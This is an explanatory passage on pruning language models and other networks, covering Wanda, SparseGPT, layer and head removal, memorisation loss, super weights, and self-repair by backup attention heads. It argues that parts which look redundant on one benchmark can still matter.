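SparseGPT involves no ordinary retraining, but the remaining weights still change, so the deleted ones may have done work that the others took over. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, avoided this problem. Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by

|w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ measures the overall size of the weight's input on some sample text. It deletes the lowest-scoring weights into each neuron and leaves the others alone.

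Wanda is close to Optimal Brain Damage applied to one neuron at a time. Deleting a weight w with input x changes the neuron's output by w·x, so the squared error is w²·x², which is the saliency formula with h = 2x². A weight of 0.1 whose input is usually about 10 contributes about 1 to the neuron's sum, while a weight of 0.5 whose input is about 1 contributes about 0.5. Wanda would therefore delete the 0.5 weight, whereas magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 weight.

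Sun and colleagues pruned half of the weights in the main layers of several Llama models and averaged their accuracy over seven tasks.

| Model | Intact | Wanda | SparseGPT | Magnitude pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 59.71% | 56.24% | 56.24% | 51.14% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 63.03% | 60.83% | 60.72% | 52.85% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 67.08% | 67.03% | 67.28% | 60.93% |

The result for the 70B model is probably the best evidence in this area that deleted weights did little. Deleting more than 30 billion weights at once, with no other changes, lowered average accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. Deleting the smallest half of the weights instead lowered it by six points, so the choice of which half to delete matters.

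Still, this result shows only that the deletion had no measured effect, which is the weakest sense of "functionless". Wanda selects weights whose contributions are small but not necessarily zero, and the test covered only seven tasks. The test rules out backups within the deleted half, but a deleted weight could still be a backup for one that Wanda kept.

The more unequal the weights' importance scores are, the more weights one can delete. *Effective Model Pruning* (Wang, Guralnik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for how many to keep. It divides each score by the total, adds up the squares of the results, and divides 1 by that sum. The answer, rounded down, is the number of top-scoring weights to keep. For scores of 4, 4, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.34. Dividing 1 by 0.34 gives about 2.9, so the rule keeps the top two. In four image classifiers,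 it removed 43 to 62% of the components, and the loss went down slightly each time.

Wang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the change in loss, but it is probably too loose to be of much use. The limit is proportional to the square of the summed sizes of all the weights. For a million weights with an average size of 0.01, that square is 100 million. The measured losses are much better evidence that the networks still worked.

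### Extreme pruning in 2026

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest published perplexities at high sparsity (the share of weights deleted). Its method, BEST, deletes weights gradually while training continues. It ranks them with the 1989 formula, ½·h·w², and estimates h from the squared gradients that the training algorithm already records. The table gives perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B, whose perplexity is 5.47 when intact.

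| Weights deleted | Wanda, no retraining | SparseGPT, no retraining | SparseGPT, then retraining | BEST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 69.91 | 26.02 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 9,313 | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | about 14,000 | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | about 640,000 | calculation failed | 35.53 | 19.67 |

LLaMA-2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 640,000 is far worse than guessing at random. Methods without retraining have improved, but their results are still poor. *ROSE* (2026), a refinement of SparseGPT, reached a perplexity of 172 on LLaMA3-8B with 80% of the weights deleted, compared with 203 for SparseGPT.

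Together, the deleted weights therefore contributed a great deal to the model's performance. Getting a usable model with a tenth of the weights requires retraining, in this case on 524 million tokens of text. Deleting the weights gradually also helps. When Jang and colleagues deleted 90% in one step and then retrained, perplexity was 14.11, compared with 11.60 for gradual deletion.

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of retraining more directly. Its method, ETAPS, also prunes in stages, but between stages it trains only a small fraction of the surviving weights. With 90% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights deleted, perplexity was 20.98, compared with 463 for the same procedure without this training.

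ETAPS uses less compute and trains on about 67 million tokens, which partly explains why its perplexities are higher than BEST's. With 95% of the weights deleted and the same amount of training text, BEST reached a perplexity of 24.34 and ETAPS 28.56.

None of these models keeps its full score. At 90% sparsity, the ETAPS model averaged 38.8% on seven tasks, compared with 60.2% for the intact model. A magnitude-pruned model got 32.8% on the same tasks, even though its perplexity was about 48,000 and it can't produce sensible text. The ETAPS model had therefore kept only about a fifth of the intact model's lead over the magnitude-pruned one. BEST did somewhat better, averaging 42.3%. Jang and colleagues also report worse results on school maths problems and on factual questions without answer options, especially at extreme sparsity.

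A network that was smaller from the start can do about as well as a pruned one. In Sun and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-2-13B scored 60.8% after losing half of its weights, while the intact LLaMA-2-7B, which has about as many weights as the pruned model, scored 59.7%. In the previous generation of Llama models, the pruned 13B model scored 59.3% and the intact 7B model scored 60.0%. Jang and colleagues found that their heavily pruned models only narrowly beat ordinary models with a similar number of weights.

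### Losses that average scores hide

Moderately pruned networks keep their overall scores but still show losses on more targeted tests. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained many pruned and unpruned image classifiers and looked for images where the two groups' most common answers differed. Overall accuracy was similar, but pruning disproportionately harmed performance on a small set of images. Many of these were unusual or noisy, and people also found them harder to classify.

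These networks kept training during pruning, so the surviving weights had a chance to compensate, but the losses remained. Some of the affected images had wrong or doubtful labels, however, so a changed answer wasn't always worse. Such changes can be hard to see in average accuracy. If one kind of image makes up 1% of the test set, a network that fails on every image of that kind loses at most one percentage point.

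Language models show a similar pattern with difficult tasks. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, named after the stretches of DNA that biologists once dismissed as useless, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023) deleted the smallest weights of pretrained language models and found that performance fell more on harder tasks. Further training on a hard task did not fully repair the damage. This is good evidence against treating small weights as junk, but the experiments used magnitude pruning, a crude way to choose which weights to remove from a language model. Pruning with Wanda instead might preserve more of the performance on hard tasks.

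A model can also give the right answer and still produce faulty output. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed neurons from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, starting with those least selective for maths problems. They counted both the correct answers and the outputs that looped or never stopped.

| Neurons removed | Correct answers | Outputs that loop or don't stop | Correct after fine-tuning | Loop or don't stop after fine-tuning |
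| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 94.5% | 0.5% | | |
| 15% | 89.2% | 16.9% | 90.3% | 10.4% |
| 25% | 82.9% | 45.7% | 86.1% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 68.7% | 99.7% | 80.6% | 22.8% |

With 30% of the neurons gone, the model still solved more than two-thirds of the problems, but almost none of its outputs ended properly. It often wrote the correct answer and then went into a loop, and Siam and colleagues counted such outputs as correct. Fine-tuning (further training on the task) partly restored both the accuracy and the proper endings. Measuring only accuracy after fine-tuning would have missed most of what the removed neurons did.

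Pruning can change a network's calculations without affecting its accuracy. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered up different parts of an image and recorded how the network's output changed. From this they calculated interactions, which are effects that depend on a combination of image patches. An interaction might raise the score for "cat" only when an ear, an eye and a whisker are all visible.

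In two image classifiers, pruning first removed interactions involving four or more image patches. About half of these had raised the score for the right answer and half had lowered it, so removing them hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy fell only when pruning began to remove interactions involving one to three patches.

Li and colleagues compare the complex interactions to noise, which seems fair for accuracy on ordinary images. But the weights behind those interactions had effects that mostly cancelled out, like those of the harmful input and the self-connection in the Space Invaders network. The interactions are calculated from the network's outputs on partly covered images, so if the interactions changed, some of those outputs changed too.

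### A single weight that a model cannot lose

In some language models, deleting one weight does more harm than deleting billions of others. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that deleting a single weight in an early layer of Llama-7B left the model unable to produce sensible text, raised its perplexity by orders of magnitude, and reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. Deleting about 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, did little harm.

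Yu and colleagues call this weight a super weight. It produces an extremely large value in the residual stream, and this value is nearly the same for every prompt. Part of the damage from removing the weight therefore resembles the effect of zeroing the attention head that always adds 100. But when they put the large value back by hand, the model recovered only part of its performance, so the weight must also contribute in other ways.

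Super weights are compatible with Wanda's success. Sun and colleagues designed Wanda's score partly because a few signals in large language models are about 100 times larger than the rest, and removing those signals does severe damage. A weight with a very large input gets a high score even if the weight itself is small. So a model can have an essential weight even when half of its other weights are nearly dispensable, and a random sample of single-weight deletions would almost certainly miss the essential one.

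### Do rare abilities go first?

The results on unusual images and hard tasks suggest that pruning damages specialised abilities first. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. They pruned three small language models without retraining them. For each model, they trained one sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity down into features, on the intact version and another on the pruned version. They counted a feature from the first autoencoder as surviving if the second had a close match for it.

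Rarely active features survived pruning much better than common ones. After the smallest 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B were deleted, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 15% of the most common fifth did. The same pattern appeared in all three models.

This is consistent with the other findings, because a model can keep a feature and still lose an ability that depends on it. The autoencoder may find a similar pattern in a middle layer even if later layers no longer use it correctly. In this example, most of the rare features had "survived" although the model was already badly damaged, its perplexity having risen from 64 to 333. A rare feature also may have nothing to do with an unusual image or a hard task.

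Borobia and colleagues' method of matching features also has a problem. When they trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting values, fewer than 4% of the features matched. Yet at low sparsity, 50 to 80% matched between intact and pruned models. They used one random seed as the reference for these comparisons, so the two autoencoders may have started from the same values. A rarely active feature changes less often during training, so it could stay close to its starting value in both autoencoders and match for that reason alone. Comparing autoencoders with different seeds would test this.

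Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features matter more to the model's output than lost ones, and found almost no difference. Removing one surviving feature from the intact Gemma 3 model changed its output probabilities by an average KL divergence of 0.695, compared with 0.696 for a lost feature. But each test replaced the model's activity with the autoencoder's copy, which missed about 37% of the variation. These copying errors probably caused most of the change in both cases and could easily have hidden any difference between the features.

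## Attention heads and layers that one benchmark calls redundant

Engineers have also tried pruning whole attention heads and layers, because this makes a model faster on almost any machine, while deleting scattered weights does so only on hardware that can skip zeros. Researchers assign functions to heads and layers most often, so when deleting one has no measured effect, people tend to treat that as a discovery about how the model works.

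### The 2019 results on attention heads

Two papers from May 2019 did much to spread the view that most attention heads are redundant. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed one head at a time in a model that translates English into French. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. The intact model scored 36.05. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence, only eight changed the score by a statistically significant amount when zeroed, and four of those raised it.

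Removing many heads together did more harm. With only a fifth of these heads left, the model scored about 30, six points lower than before but still high enough to indicate a reasonable translation. Across the whole model, Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads before the score dropped sharply. In BERT, an early Google language model, they could remove about 40%. So 92% of the heads that read the English sentence had no detectable effect when removed one at a time, but far fewer could be removed together without harming the model's performance. Small losses may have added up, or some heads may have compensated for the loss of others.

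Michel and colleagues also warned that their results came from specific and rather small test sets. When they again removed single heads, this time testing on deliberately different text, the effects on the two test sets had a correlation above 0.5. Heads that matter on one kind of text therefore tend to matter on another, but a correlation of that size allows many exceptions.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed even more. In a model that translates English into Russian, they pruned 38 of the 48 heads that read the English sentence and lost only 0.15 BLEU. For film and television subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. They had first found that some heads attend to the neighbouring word, some link a verb to its subject or object, and one attends to the rarest words in the sentence. Pruning removed these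 specialised heads last.

But the part of the model that contains these heads kept training during the pruning. Voita and colleagues froze the part that produces the Russian sentence so that it could not take over the work of the missing heads, but the surviving heads still could. Some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. As with AlexNet, the small loss shows only that the remaining parts can learn to do the whole job. The full model scored 29.6. When Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention, leaving 26 of the 144 heads, the model scored 28.90, slightly better than the 28.41 of a model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads.

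### Better at Wikipedia, worse at recitation

Language models can recite some passages from their training text word for word. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested whether a model keeps this ability after they remove attention heads that appear redundant on an ordinary benchmark. They gave the model the first k tokens of a training passage and let it continue, always choosing the most probable next token. They counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next k tokens exactly.

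To select the heads, they gave each one a gate, b, and multiplied the head's output by it:

b = 1 if σ(α) > 0.5, and otherwise b = 0

Here α is an adjustable number, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Every α starts at 5, where σ(α) is about 0.993, so all the heads start switched on. Training leaves the model's own weights alone and adjusts only the α values, to reduce

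max(0, L_gated − L_intact) + λ · Σ σ(α)

where each L is the prediction loss on text from the benchmark and λ is 0.0001. The first term is zero as long as the gated model predicts the text at least as well as the intact one. The second term adds a small penalty for every head, which is larger when α is higher. If a head doesn't help with the benchmark text, only the penalty acts on its α, which drifts down until the gate closes.

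A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 provides no gradient for training, so Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used the smooth σ(α) in place of b when calculating gradients. After 1,000 steps, they kept the gates from the step with the best loss relative to the intact model.

In the experiments of Voita and colleagues, the remaining heads learned to perform the functions of removed heads. That cannot happen here because the weights stay frozen. The table gives the results for GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the last column is an average over five random selections of heads.

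| | Intact | Heads selected on WikiText | Random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads removed (of 1,200) | 0 | 729 | 729 |
| WikiText perplexity | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Passages recited, 16 tokens | 5,590 | 315 | 140 |
| Passages recited, 32 tokens | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| Passages recited, 50 tokens | 4,800 | 1,103 | 910 |

The 729 heads seem harmful on WikiText, because GPT-2-XL predicts the articles better without them. But after they were removed, the model could no longer recite 91.5% of the passages it could previously recite at 32 tokens. Removing 729 randomly chosen heads, as a control, made the model worse.

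Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro learned the gates on some Wikipedia articles and tested them on others, so perplexity may have improved because the selection tailored the model to that kind of text. They report each pruned model's score only on the benchmark used to select its heads, so their results don't show whether the improvement extends to anything else.

LAMBADA, a second benchmark, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Gates learned on it removed a different set of 558 heads from GPT-2-XL, and accuracy rose from 61.28% to 61.48%. Recitation at 32 tokens fell to 1,133 passages. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across many heads, since removing either set suppresses it. That is plausible, but the sets contain 729 and 558 of the model's 1,200 heads, so they must share at least 87, and the shared heads could still cause much of the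 loss.

### Did the heads hold the memorised text?

One explanation is that the removed heads stored or retrieved the memorised passages. A head useful only for recitation would not help to predict unfamiliar articles, so the gates would tend to switch it off. The heads' attention patterns provide some evidence for this. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one position can retrieve exact information from it. In the intact GPT-2-XL, heads put more than 95% of their attention on a single position 1.76 times as often for memorised passages as for others. After pruning, the ratio fell to 1.32. The gap between the scores of the model's two highest-scoring tokens also roughly halved on memorised passages, from 7.68 to 3.86, but fell only from 2.02 to 1.76 on others.

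Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call this evidence correlational. Concentrated attention, confidence and recitation declined together, and the researchers did not test whether one decline caused another.

The other explanation is that recitation is fragile, and removing many heads of any kind disturbs it. To count as memorised at k = 32, a passage needs 32 correct tokens in a row. Suppose that the pruned model gets each token right with a probability of 0.926, whatever happened at the others. The chance of getting all 32 right is

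0.926³² ≈ 0.085

which is the share of passages that survived, 473 out of 5,540. A model that still knew about 93% of the memorised tokens could therefore appear to have lost more than 91% of the passages.

The other passage lengths fit this explanation. With 50-token prompts, the model still recited 23% of the passages, although it had to continue for longer without a mistake. By the same calculation, that is about 97% accuracy per token, compared with 84% for 16-token prompts. This comparison is rough because the three counts come from different sets of passages, but a longer prompt should not help a model recite text it no longer contains.

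The random controls are harder to interpret. A model with a perplexity of 147 can hardly recite anything, so the random result for GPT-2-XL doesn't distinguish between the explanations. GPT-2-XL's recitation counts are identical in the WikiText and LAMBADA experiments (140, 330 and 910), although one removed 729 heads and the other 558, so at least one set of counts is probably a mistake.

The controls for Pythia-2.8B, which could recite all 20,000 of its test passages when intact, are more informative. At 32 tokens, the model could still recite 6,995 passages after losing 249 heads selected with LAMBADA, and 7,326 after losing 249 random heads. The choice of heads therefore made little difference, which is hard to explain if a special group held the text. But when Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 396 heads selected with WikiText, the model could recite only 2,875 passages, compared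 with 4,326 after random removal. The randomly pruned model was better at recitation despite being much worse at predicting ordinary text. This favours the first explanation, although the difference in recitation disappears at 50 tokens (4,770 and 4,661).

Fragility probably accounts for most of the loss, though some of the selected heads may also have been particularly useful for recitation. A more direct test would give the pruned model the correct passage up to each position and count how many next tokens it predicts correctly. If it predicts most of them, it still stores the text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that other prompts or ways of choosing tokens might recover the training text, so their method does not guarantee privacy.

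On either explanation, the 729 heads fail the second test of being functionless. Switching them off changed the model's output on thousands of passages.

### Why a model can run with a layer missing

In a network without a residual stream, each layer works only on the output of the layer before it. Deleting one layer would give the next layer numbers in a form that it has never received. In a transformer, each layer adds to what is already there:

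xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

where xₗ is the residual stream before layer l, and fₗ(xₗ) is what the layer adds. The final vector is the original input plus the sum of all these additions. Deleting a layer removes one term from the sum and slightly changes the inputs to the later layers. If the missing term was small, the later layers receive almost what they expect.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) used this argument in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* to predict that the deeper layers would be the easiest to remove. Deleting an early layer disturbs every layer after it, and the residual stream also tends to change less from one deep layer to the next. They found the block of consecutive layers whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, deleted it, and repaired the join with a little fine-tuning. Llama-2 models kept their scores on MMLU, a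 four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, until about half of their layers were gone. Their scores then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came when 35% of the layers were removed from Mistral-7B and 20% from the Qwen models.

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) rated single layers in a similar way. Their score, Block Influence, measures how much a layer changes the residual stream. They deleted the layers with the lowest scores and concluded that the layers of language models are highly redundant.

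A layer that barely changes the residual stream can still determine the model's answer. Suppose the residual stream is (100, −1) and a layer adds (0, 2), which makes it (100, 1). The residual stream before and after the layer has a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means identical directions. But if the later layers produce "yes" when the second number is positive and "no" when it is negative, deleting this layer changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

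Gromov and colleagues also found losses when they looked beyond MMLU. The fine-tuned models got steadily worse at predicting ordinary text as they lost layers, even while their MMLU scores held. Llama-2-70B also got worse immediately on GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short scene. HellaSwag is also multiple choice, so the answer format alone can't explain why MMLU scores held up. Gromov and colleagues suggested that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

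### Reasoning after layers are removed

Some newer models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from one of them, Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was close to zero by the time a tenth of the layers were gone.

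They also varied how long the model could reason, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still did better with more tokens, but with two or three removed, extra tokens hardly helped. The paper's introduction describes a collapse after removing a single layer, which fits the results for a second model, s1.1-7B, better than those for Qwen3-8B. When Wang and colleagues removed each layer of s1.1-7B in turn, nearly every removal hurt its reasoning on the AIME problems. There were only 30 problems, so each counts for more than three percentage points, and small differences between layers mean little.

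Many of the pruned models got stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an output as looping if it repeated some string of 30 tokens at least ten times. Removing two layers from Qwen3-8B with the ShortGPT method raised the share of its outputs that looped from a tenth to all of them. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the loops but did not restore the accuracy.

One AIME problem, whose answer is 110, requires first finding a prime number. With one layer missing, s1.1-7B correctly found 17 but then kept repeating the same statement about it. After fine-tuning, the model no longer repeated itself, but it chose 11 as the prime and answered 5. Someone who checked only for repetition would have thought the model had recovered.

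Pruning can hurt a model even when the answer is short, so the greater chance of error in long answers is only part of the problem. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, which require only a single-digit answer. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered its accuracy. On a longer problem, a pruned model set up every step correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Removing layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B made it write far more mismatched brackets in code.

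Removals affected summarisation much less, except when they damaged the model's writing in general. Someone who tested only summaries could therefore call a layer redundant even though the model needs it for sums or brackets.

Shrestha and colleagues then tried to repair models that had lost several layers. They fine-tuned them on answers written by the intact versions. After losing a quarter of its layers, Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63% on benchmarks that require written answers. Training every remaining weight specifically on GSM8K problems also left a large gap on new problems from the same benchmark:

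| Model | Intact | Layers removed | Best score after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | | 11.3% |

Much longer retraining did not always restore accuracy either. Minitron is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that was trained on about 94 billion tokens after half of its layers were removed. Removing the layers cut its accuracy on the one-digit problems from 58% to 13%, and Shrestha and colleagues report that neither the long training nor their own further fine-tuning restored it. Minitron's developers report better results on other tests after several more stages of training.

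Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*, had far more success by alternating small cuts with training. They reduced Llama3-8B to about five billion weights, and its GSM8K score fell only from 54.7% to 52.5%. When they made the same cuts in one step and then trained the model, it scored 44.6%. They also reduced Gemma2-9B to about five billion weights, and its score rose from 70.0% to 70.6%.

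As with other retrained networks, we can learn little from these scores about what the deleted parts had been doing. Zhao and colleagues trained the models on a large collection of maths problems while shrinking them, but did not give this extra training to the intact models they compared them with. They also mostly deleted parts of layers rather than whole ones. Llama3-8B lost only its last two layers, plus 7,000 neurons in each layer. Adapting to narrower layers may be easier than adapting to fewer layers, since the model keeps nearly the same number of steps.

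A pruned model can be damaged even when its maths score is preserved, as the looping outputs of Siam and colleagues' model showed. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that a pruned model may also reach the right answer through worse reasoning.

### What the later layers do

If a model can lose many of its deeper layers and still pass MMLU, it may use them poorly. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what all the later layers added.

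Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, but changed the model's prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. The later layers therefore seem to work fairly independently of one another, each adjusting the probabilities of the next token. This independence also helps explain why models keep working when later layers are removed.

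In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text. Except for a few layers near the top, skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later positions. This is compatible with the damage to long reasoning because the experiment used a fixed text. When a model writes its own answer, a late layer that passes almost nothing forward inside the network can still affect later positions by helping to choose the tokens they use. For example, if removing a late layer turns 192 into 364, the rest of the calculation starts from the wrong number.

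Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that harder problems need more depth. They calculated the average position of the layers that mattered, giving more weight to those with larger effects. This average did not move deeper for harder maths problems or for questions that required more steps. They used only 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small shift.

Csordás and colleagues also predicted the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the much shallower 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model performed similar calculations in smaller steps. The researchers conclude that current models use their depth inefficiently. But a layer that takes a small step still contributes to the result. They also compared 132 language models and found that deeper ones generally scored higher, even after controlling for other aspects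 of size.

### Redundant for which test?

*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that redundancy depends on the model and on the text and score used to choose which layers to remove. If it depended only on the model, roughly the same layers should look redundant whatever the text or score. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), which is mainly about vision models, cites experiments by Kim and colleagues on Llama and Qwen in which the apparently redundant layers changed substantially with the score. The two sets of heads selected in GPT-2-XL using WikiText and LAMBADA suggest the same for attention heads.

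Qiao, Zhang and Feng (2025) found in *IG-Pruning* that models with different layers removed can have similar perplexities but very different results on other tasks. They therefore let the selection depend on the input. They sorted texts into groups by meaning and learned a separate set of gates for each group, with one gate for each layer's block of attention heads and one for its block of neurons. When Llama-3-8B skipped a quarter of these blocks, it kept 87% of its average score on six multiple-choice tasks, compared with 76% for the best fixed selection. This suggests that different texts need different blocks, but the training text and selection method also differed from those of the fixed approaches, which could account for part of the gain.

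Redundancy on one task may be all an engineer needs. A company that needs a model only to sort emails into categories has good reason to use a pruned version that sorts a large and varied sample as well as the original, even if pruning made it worse at reciting old web pages or solving competition problems.

That sample isn't enough to establish what a head or layer does. A benchmark score can't show whether a part is inactive on those inputs or active but not needed for the benchmark, much as ordinary medical examinations missed the effects of cutting the corpus callosum. If the remaining weights stayed frozen, a good score supports a claim about that model, that replacement value and that kind of test. For example, "These 729 heads are redundant for predicting WikiText" could be true even if removing them made the model lose thousands of memorised passages.

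## Backup heads that matter only after other heads are removed

Removing almost any single attention head from Michel and colleagues' translation model had no detectable effect, but removing many together did. One possible reason is that later parts of a network can compensate for a missing head within a single run of the model, without retraining. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make both the missing head and the parts that compensate for it look unimportant.

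### How GPT-2-small finds the right name

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2-small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher raw score than the wrong name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's score was 3.56 higher on average.

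A simple rule solves the task: list the names, cross out the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Of the model's 144 attention heads, Wang and colleagues found 26 that together do roughly this:

- Heads in the earlier layers detect that John has already appeared, and record where.
- Four heads in layers 7 and 8 use this information to steer later heads away from John.
- Three "name-mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 attend mostly to Mary and copy the name they attend to into the output.
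- Two "negative name-mover" heads lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the other heads in the circuit when they removed all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The margin fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that contributed directly to the answer after the removal, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two copied John.

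Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. The margin fell from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much of the margin comes directly from that head. The table gives these direct contributions before and after the removal. The rest of the margin comes from other parts, such as the blocks of neurons.

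| | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers contributed nearly the whole margin, yet removing them reduced it by only about a ninth. The eight heads called "the backups" roughly tripled their contribution, but this made up for less than half of what the name movers had contributed. The other 133 heads, which together had been lowering the margin, now raised it, and this change made up for slightly more than the backups did.

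Wang and colleagues also found that their circuit was incomplete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compared the two margins. The margins stayed close for most sets of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09. Parts of the model outside the circuit can evidently help with the task after some sets of heads are removed, and nobody has identified all of these parts.

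### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a larger model and on a different task. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They gave a seven-billion-weight version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

One study compared each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer with the drop in that score when the layer was ablated. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. This was unexpected, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and can also disrupt the layers after it.

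Two changes in later layers explained this self-repair. First, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more. For example, ablating the heads in layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. Second, some late blocks of neurons that normally lower the score of the preferred answer lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the recovery came from the blocks of neurons.

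Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with spare parts. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

### Backups and erasers

A backup head takes over when the main head is removed. The late blocks of neurons in Chinchilla act partly as erasers, which cancel some of what an earlier part adds. In both cases, removing the main head can lower the score of the right answer by the same small amount. Suppose the main head adds 1 to that score. If a backup adds nothing while the main head is present and 0.7 once it is removed, their combined contribution falls from 1 to 0.7. If an eraser always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the main head adds, the combined contribution falls from 0.3 to 0.

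| Parts removed | Score with a backup | Score with an eraser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 0.3 |
| main head | 0.7 | 0 |
| backup or eraser | 1 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

Removing the main head lowers the score by 0.3 in either network, even though the backup can do most of the main head's job and the eraser can do none of it. A researcher can tell them apart by then removing the second part as well, which lowers the score by another 0.7 if it is the backup and changes nothing if it is the eraser. The eraser can also be detected in the intact network, where removing it raises the score, much as a second lesion improved vision in Sprague's cats.

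### Single heads, ordinary text and normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair on ordinary text instead of a single task in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, in several models and on up to a million tokens. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score of the right token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired the other 0.3.

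Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the score rose after the ablation. Because repair is often incomplete, ablating a head that contributes a lot will usually still have some effect, so ablation can still help find important heads.

Part of the repair comes from normalisation rather than from another head or neuron. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the scores.

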